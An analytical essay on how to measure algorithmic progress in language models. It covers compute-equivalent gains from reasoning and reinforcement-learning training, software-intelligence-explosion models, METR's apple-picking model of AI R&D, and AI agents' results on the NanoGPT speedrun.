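The training still matters, because it taught the model to use such long reasoning productively. The training and the long reasoning depend on each other, so the split between them is partly conventional. The extra cost per answer may also shrink. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of any fixed ability falls fast, although harder tasks keep requiring more steps.

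A single multiplier also doesn't measure the pace of later progress. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Developers also made other improvements in that time, so reasoning training can't account for the whole difference.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

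Later research on reinforcement learning offers a better way to describe such gains. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare training recipes, mostly on mathematics problems. They described each recipe with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves before that training. A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute, M is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

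Some changes mainly help a model reach its ceiling sooner. For example, organising the work so that chips spend less time idle is an ordinary efficiency gain. Other changes raise the ceiling. The programs that generate answers and the programs that learn from them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which disturbs training. Reducing this mismatch by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

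Suppose that this fix changed only the ceiling and that B is 1. The compute-equivalent gain is then (0.61 − R) ÷ (0.52 − R), where R is the target. The last column assumes that other tuning gave 10x at every target.

| Target share of problems solved | Gain from the precision fix | Log share of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.75x | 20% |
| 0.50 | 5.5x | 43% |
| 0.51 | 10x | 50% |
| 0.519 | 91x | 66% |
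| 0.55 | undefined | undefined |

A change of number format isn't a new paradigm, yet its gain becomes undefined above 0.52. An infinite gain is therefore poor evidence that a method is fundamentally new, because the old recipe may just have had a fault that more compute couldn't fix.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries before training and once in two afterwards, training has cut the average number of tries needed 50-fold. That is a measurable gain in efficiency, though it saves compute when the model answers rather than when it trains. If the original model never solves the problem, the gain is again undefined.

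Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by giving models up to 1,024 tries at each problem. Reinforcement learning usually raised the success rate on a single try but often lowered the share of problems solved at least once, especially in mathematics. But training one model on mathematics raised both measures on BoxNet, a reasoning task the original model rarely solved. Single-try success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

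The apparent new ability in the BoxNet result may not be new. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training can widen the range of problems solved just by making rare strategies more common. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. That is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

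In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same issue with small models that learned chess. They measured both pretraining and reinforcement learning in FLOPs to compare them directly. When a model had one try at each puzzle, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose as total compute grew, from 5% to 32% for the smallest model in this comparison. When models had 16 tries, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

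On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could raise the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never made, though it also reinforced wrong ones. Because those correct moves had some probability before training, the gain is finite, but the ability would have looked new to someone who had sampled only a few moves beforehand.

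### Testing the two views on science questions

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists training on human feedback, reasoning and image handling among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. A commenter replied that a much smaller model with human feedback or reasoning training can match a larger one without it, which is a measurable gain. But the same commenter wrote that reasoning training made possible advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that is literally true, no larger model without reasoning training can match those abilities, so the gain can't be measured by this comparison.

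GPQA Diamond shows where each side is right. Suppose GPT-4o answers half the questions correctly, which is odds of 1 to 1, and o1 answers 75% correctly, which is odds of 3 to 1. If a plain model needs 9 times the compute to triple its odds, the odds grow with the square root of compute.

If GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, matching o1 would take a plain model about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is less than the largest recent pretraining runs, so the commenter's comparison is realistic. A score of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) would take 361 times GPT-4o's compute, and a score of 99% would take 9,801 times as much, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. Ho and Berg warn that such amounts can be "purely fictional", because there isn't enough text for a run that large. Byrnes is right that at that scale the formula no longer describes a saving in compute that anyone could make.

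Now suppose the same questions appear as photographs. A model that accepts only text can only guess, so the gain from handling images is undefined at any score above chance. This depends on the test's rules, because the old model regains most of its ability if it may use a separate program to turn the photographs into text.

This matters most for a history that begins after the transformer. In the NanoGPT speedrun, deep ideas accounted for about 11% of a 31x gain. If we add a 10x gain for reasoning training and count it as a new method, the share from new methods rises to about 47%. With a 100x gain, it would be 62%. These estimates are rough because they mix training time with benchmark scores, but leaving reasoning out because it is hard to express as an efficiency gain also changes the share substantially.

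### Innovations that make larger runs possible

Some of the most useful innovations save almost no arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues report that Google pretrained the largest PaLM model on 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours. The same run would have taken one chip about 840 years. Methods for dividing training among many chips made PaLM possible, but they have a compute-equivalent gain of 1x and a log share of zero because they don't reduce the FLOPs.

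If we measured time instead, parallel training would get credit for a speed-up of up to 6,144x, more than the entire 3,360x in the swap experiments. That would be too much credit, because Google also had to buy the chips.

FlashAttention has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it can cut training time by up to 3x without saving FLOPs. Byrnes guesses that all such optimisations together might give a 20x improvement over an early, careless program, and perhaps 3x over one that engineers had already worked on for some months. He thinks they matter as much for cost as savings in arithmetic do.

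The value of a stability fix depends on how long the run lasts. Khatri and colleagues first compared training recipes in runs of only 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, because some recipes became unstable beyond that. Their final recipe kept improving for 100,000 chip-hours. A fix that only prevents a late collapse would show no efficiency gain in the short runs, and its gain would be undefined in a longer run where the collapse would occur.

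Rerunning old models on modern software also hides some of these innovations. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, whereas *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found a halving time of nine months. The later study gives two likely reasons for the difference. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and the 2020 comparison ran older models with newer software libraries, so it didn't count the gains from those libraries.

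Larger runs can also make other methods worthwhile. Ho suggests that training on human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Parallel training and stability fixes therefore deserve some credit for those methods too. One could measure that credit by estimating how large the biggest runs would have been without parallel training and stability fixes. But forecasters already count the growth of those runs as growth in compute, so counting it as algorithmic progress too would count the same gain twice.

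## How much do forecasts depend on the ratio?

The ratio matters for forecasts only if AI speeds up one kind of progress more than the other. If automation made both finding new methods and refining known ones ten times faster, overall progress would be ten times faster regardless of the ratio. If the speed-up is uneven, the result also depends on how the two kinds of work combine to produce progress.

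### A toy calculation

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI makes work on known methods ten times faster and leaves the search for new methods unchanged. Let n be the share of progress that comes from new methods. If the two kinds of progress add, the overall speed-up is 10 × (1 − n) + n. If each step of progress needs both kinds of work, one after the other, a step that used to take a year now takes n + (1 − n) ÷ 10 years. The speed-up is then 1 divided by that number.

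| Share of new methods | Speed-up if the two kinds add | Speed-up if each step needs both in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1x | 5.3x |
| 50% | 5.5x | 1.8x |
| 90% | 1.9x | 1.1x |

Adding the gains from new methods and from efficiency makes sense for a company where one team tests architectures while others filter data or write faster code, and each improvement goes into the next model without waiting for the rest. Treating them as a sequence makes more sense if refinements of a method soon run out, so that further tuning has to wait for the next new method, and if a new method is of little use until somebody has tuned it. Real research has some of both, since rotary position encoding could not have come before the transformer, but cleaner text would have helped LSTMs too.

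The adding column uses the share of the gains, measured in logarithms, while the sequence column uses the share of research time, which nobody has measured well. If we put two of the earlier shares into the adding formula, the speedrun's 11% for deep ideas gives a speed-up of 9.0x, and the swap experiments' 72% for new methods gives 3.5x.

In the sequential case, even infinitely fast refinement can't speed up progress by more than 1 ÷ n, or 2x when new methods take half the time. Readers raised the same point about programming in response to a note by METR researcher Kwa (2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that, if the code was as good as before, the gain in a researcher's total output was above 2x in every standard economic model he used. One reply describes being able to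 test more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If AI research works like that, a lot of extra code could bring little extra progress.

Even a little help with new ideas would greatly raise the speedup in the bottom row of the table, the 90% case. If AI also doubled the speed of the search for new methods, the speedup would rise from 1.9x to 2.8x when the gains add, and from 1.1x to 2.2x when they come in sequence.

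### How explosion models use past progress

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduce the question to the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

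They illustrate it with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it is over in a month and a half. When each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, it takes 75% as long, and the formula reaches infinite progress after eight months. (In reality, physical limits would stop it at some point.)

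Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster only if r is above 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 1.4 it takes 18% less time.

The model depends on past progress because r is also the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. Epoch AI's median estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. Its central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

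Eth and Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements from capability improvements, which let systems do new things or do old things better, and they think new capabilities matter much more. But their r covers both, because they count a capability improvement as one doubling of software if it raises the systems' intellectual output as much as doubling efficiency would. No separate figures exist for the two kinds. Having them would change the model little, because it starts when AI can do every task in AI research, and such AI would be as good at inventing methods as at tuning them.

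The ratio becomes important if AI systems are, for some time, good at only one of the two kinds of work. Suppose that agents can only refine known methods, that r has been 1.4, and that people's effort on both kinds of work has grown at the same rate. The r for refinement alone is then 1.4 × (1 − n), where n is the share of past progress that came from new methods. This exceeds 1 only if n is below 29%. The speedrun's 11% gives an r of about 1.2, and the swap experiments' 72% gives about 0.4, so the choice between two published shares can determine whether the model predicts explosive progress. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 1.4 comes from image recognition and both shares come from language models.

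### Gains that needed larger training runs

Anson Ho of Epoch AI has a different objection to using past progress this way. The explosion models treat the gains from training ever larger transformers as the result of research effort, alone or together with the compute used for experiments. Ho knows of none that counts the growth of training runs as a source of software progress. The models therefore overstate what research would achieve on fixed hardware.

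Forethought estimates that from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about 14 times with the actual growth in compute, but only about 7 times with compute held fixed. If r were halved in the same way, a value of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, well below the threshold.

A second correction works in the opposite direction. The usual estimates of r for language models are based on efficiency improving 3x a year, but Ho now believes the rate is closer to 10x. By his own definition of r, the faster rate would only about double r, because the logarithm of 10 is about twice that of 3, though he writes that it would raise r several-fold. On these rough numbers, the two corrections cancel out. Ho considers the net effect unclear, though he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to.

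Automated researchers might avoid needing larger runs by finding new methods that scale well, or many improvements that help equally at every size. Ho expects both to be hard, because otherwise people would probably have found them already, but he can't rule out that millions of very capable AI researchers would succeed.

The first possibility is stronger than it looks, because a company that discovered a successor as good as the transformer today could use it immediately in a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs and get most of the benefit at once. For forecasts that assume fixed hardware, how often researchers find such ideas therefore matters more than how much the transformer gained from scaling. Testing the ideas would still be a problem, since an OpenAI researcher whom Ho cites says that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

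Better data may be an exception to this argument. In the year before Ho wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scaling does. If agents could build better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, progress might stay fast without larger training runs or a new architecture.

### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, published in April 2026 by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, replaces the single stock of progress with two. In the model, possible improvements are like apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but an AI agent is like a short robot that picks quickly and reaches only a fraction λ of them.

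Let H be the spending on people and A the spending on agents, and let h and a be the rates at which each finds apples that are still on the tree. The share of apples left is

λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick. The second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. A company can't change the second term by spending more on agents.

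Agents therefore make faster progress than people at first, but then stop improving while people continue. A second run of the same agent adds much less than the first, because the first run found most of the improvements the agent can find. An agent that starts from an algorithm people have already improved will gain less at first but end up with a better algorithm than one that starts from scratch.

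The best plan for a company is to spend on agents until a further dollar achieves as much with people, and then to spend only on people. If agents are worth using at all, the switch comes when A reaches

(1/a) × ln[λ(a − h) ÷ ((1 − λ)h)]

The next table shows this calculation for a hypothetical case in which agents pick apples ten times as fast as people per dollar. One unit of spending is the amount people alone would need to pick 63% of the apples.

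| Share of apples agents can reach | Spending on agents before the switch | Apples left at the switch | Spending on people alone for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.13 | 78% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 44% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 11% | 2.20 |

After the switch, people remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before, so the agents cause a single jump but no lasting acceleration. This is the main difference from the standard models, in which AI permanently raises the rate of progress, either by making each researcher more productive or by adding researchers. A better generation of agents reaches higher apples and causes another jump. Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look smooth, because companies release new models so often.

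In a second version of the model, the agents can also improve themselves. Each generation picks every apple it can reach, and the next generation's reach rises in proportion to the total harvest. If picking one more apple raises the reach by β, and f is the number of apples per unit of height just above the current reach, the process sustains itself when f × β is greater than 1. An explosion could then begin without any agent having a deep idea, if there are enough simple improvements slightly harder than those the agents can already find. We can't tell whether there are enough from the ratio for the whole history of AI.

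λ also differs from the share of past progress that came from making known methods more efficient. Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent can find, and λ describes improvements nobody has made yet. The historical shares describe improvements people have already found. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining has relatively few low apples, because testing a change at scale takes a long, expensive run. Prompts and the software around a model are much cheaper to test, so agents should do well there.

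The model's most doubtful assumption is that the stock of apples is fixed. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery makes room for further discoveries by agents. Muon is a clear example from the speedrun, where 11 later records modified it. If every new method allows more easy refinements, agents will never run out of them for long, but their pace will depend on how quickly new methods arrive. This is close to the sequential case of the toy calculation. The model also leaves out people who work with AI help, and the cost of compute for experiments.

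METR used the idea in July 2026 to measure agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, and looked for the budget at which agents stop being better value than people. It started six agent runs from a record set in March. After more than $10,000 of spending, it put that budget at between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared on retesting, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At METR's estimated price, $3,000 of human labour buys a gain of about 1.2%, so the agents' advantage was small. This isn't a strong test of the apple-picking model, because METR's method assumes that agents' returns fall off faster than people's.

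### What agents have contributed so far

By April 2026, four records in the speedrun had been credited in part to AI systems. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of them. One replaced slow Python loops with library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and the other merged two operations on the chip to avoid writing an intermediate result to memory, for about 0.9%. Both are standard optimisations. Cunningham and Shetty contrast them with Muon, but Muon came early in the contest, when large gains were still available. The AI systems' gains were close to the contest's median.

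The optimiser track of the same contest gives a more direct comparison. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and they try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect let Claude Code and Codex work on this track for two weeks, and the agents made about 10,000 training runs (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, May 2026). Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

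The agents did this by tuning and combining existing methods. After the researchers restarted Claude Code, it found Contra-Muon, a variation on Muon, in a contributor's public submission, and Contra-Muon became a central part of the winning entry. In a separate attempt where every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

Poor tuning may have contributed to that failure, along with a lack of ideas. When the agents tried a new optimiser, they didn't always adjust the learning rate to suit it, and they abandoned some promising directions too early. Codex also stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, which was too early to judge their final quality. These mistakes would have made a good idea look bad. Prime Intellect regards the results as closer to a lower bound on what such agents can do.

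Prime Intellect's later comparison, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covered 153 runs by 18 models by August 2026. By then the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap between the 3,290-step baseline and the human record. The next model, Opus 5, needed 2,920 steps and closed 54%. Fable 5 would have beaten the best human entry of three months earlier by a wide margin.

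These scores show that agents improved quickly, but not whether they had begun to invent methods. Fewer steps could come from better tuning, borrowed methods or original ones. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.5 got down to only 3,234 steps in a run of about a day, but in May it had reached 2,950 with more time, access to human records and occasional intervention by the researchers. Prime Intellect has published 41 of the agents' full work logs, so somebody could classify the agents' ideas as METR classified the records.

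This evidence suggests that, up to the summer of 2026, agents working alone mostly refined and combined known methods. The study by Li and colleagues, which found three novel solutions among 252, also supports this. But each of these tests gave agents a fixed target and rewarded small, safe gains. Most human contestants also import and adapt known ideas under those conditions.

### Famous proofs and faster research

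Results in mathematics from late 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can produce new methods. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). OpenAI also published an AI-generated way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Decades of human work had reached about n^2.37. Sherry and Thompson required a new algorithm to have a lower growth rate, so this method counts as new by the strictest test for classical algorithms.

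The apple-picking model can accommodate such jumps. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's problems, that about six hundred remained, and that the next big advance in the models might solve a few more. The autumn's proofs fit that expectation, except that these problems were among the hardest in their fields. Agents' reach evidently grew a lot in a few months, so the failed search for novel optimisers in May is a poor guide to what the newest models would do.

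Still, mathematicians had already stated the conjecture, and a computer can check a proof. A new training method is harder to check, because the final test is a large training run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Models did less well on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning helps less with choosing a research direction, because a computer can't check the choice.

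Meanwhile, AI research itself has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks at the company, internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

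METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, the figure that Tadepalli disputes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of new methods would be such a bottleneck. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR looked for a shortage of new methods.

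A twofold acceleration implies that research labour has sped up by more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Training compute also drives capabilities, and AI hasn't made it grow faster, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x.

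Suppose in the toy calculation that AI makes refinement ten times faster and leaves the search for new methods unchanged, and that algorithms overall improve 2 to 3 times as fast as a result. If the two kinds of progress add, new methods must make up 78% to 89% of progress. If each step needs both in sequence, the search for new methods must take only 26% to 44% of research time. Cotra gets the same acceleration without distinguishing the two kinds, because in her calculation the limit is a shortage of compute for experiments. The overall pace at Anthropic is therefore consistent with almost any ratio, and forecasters who want to use the ratio need other evidence for it.
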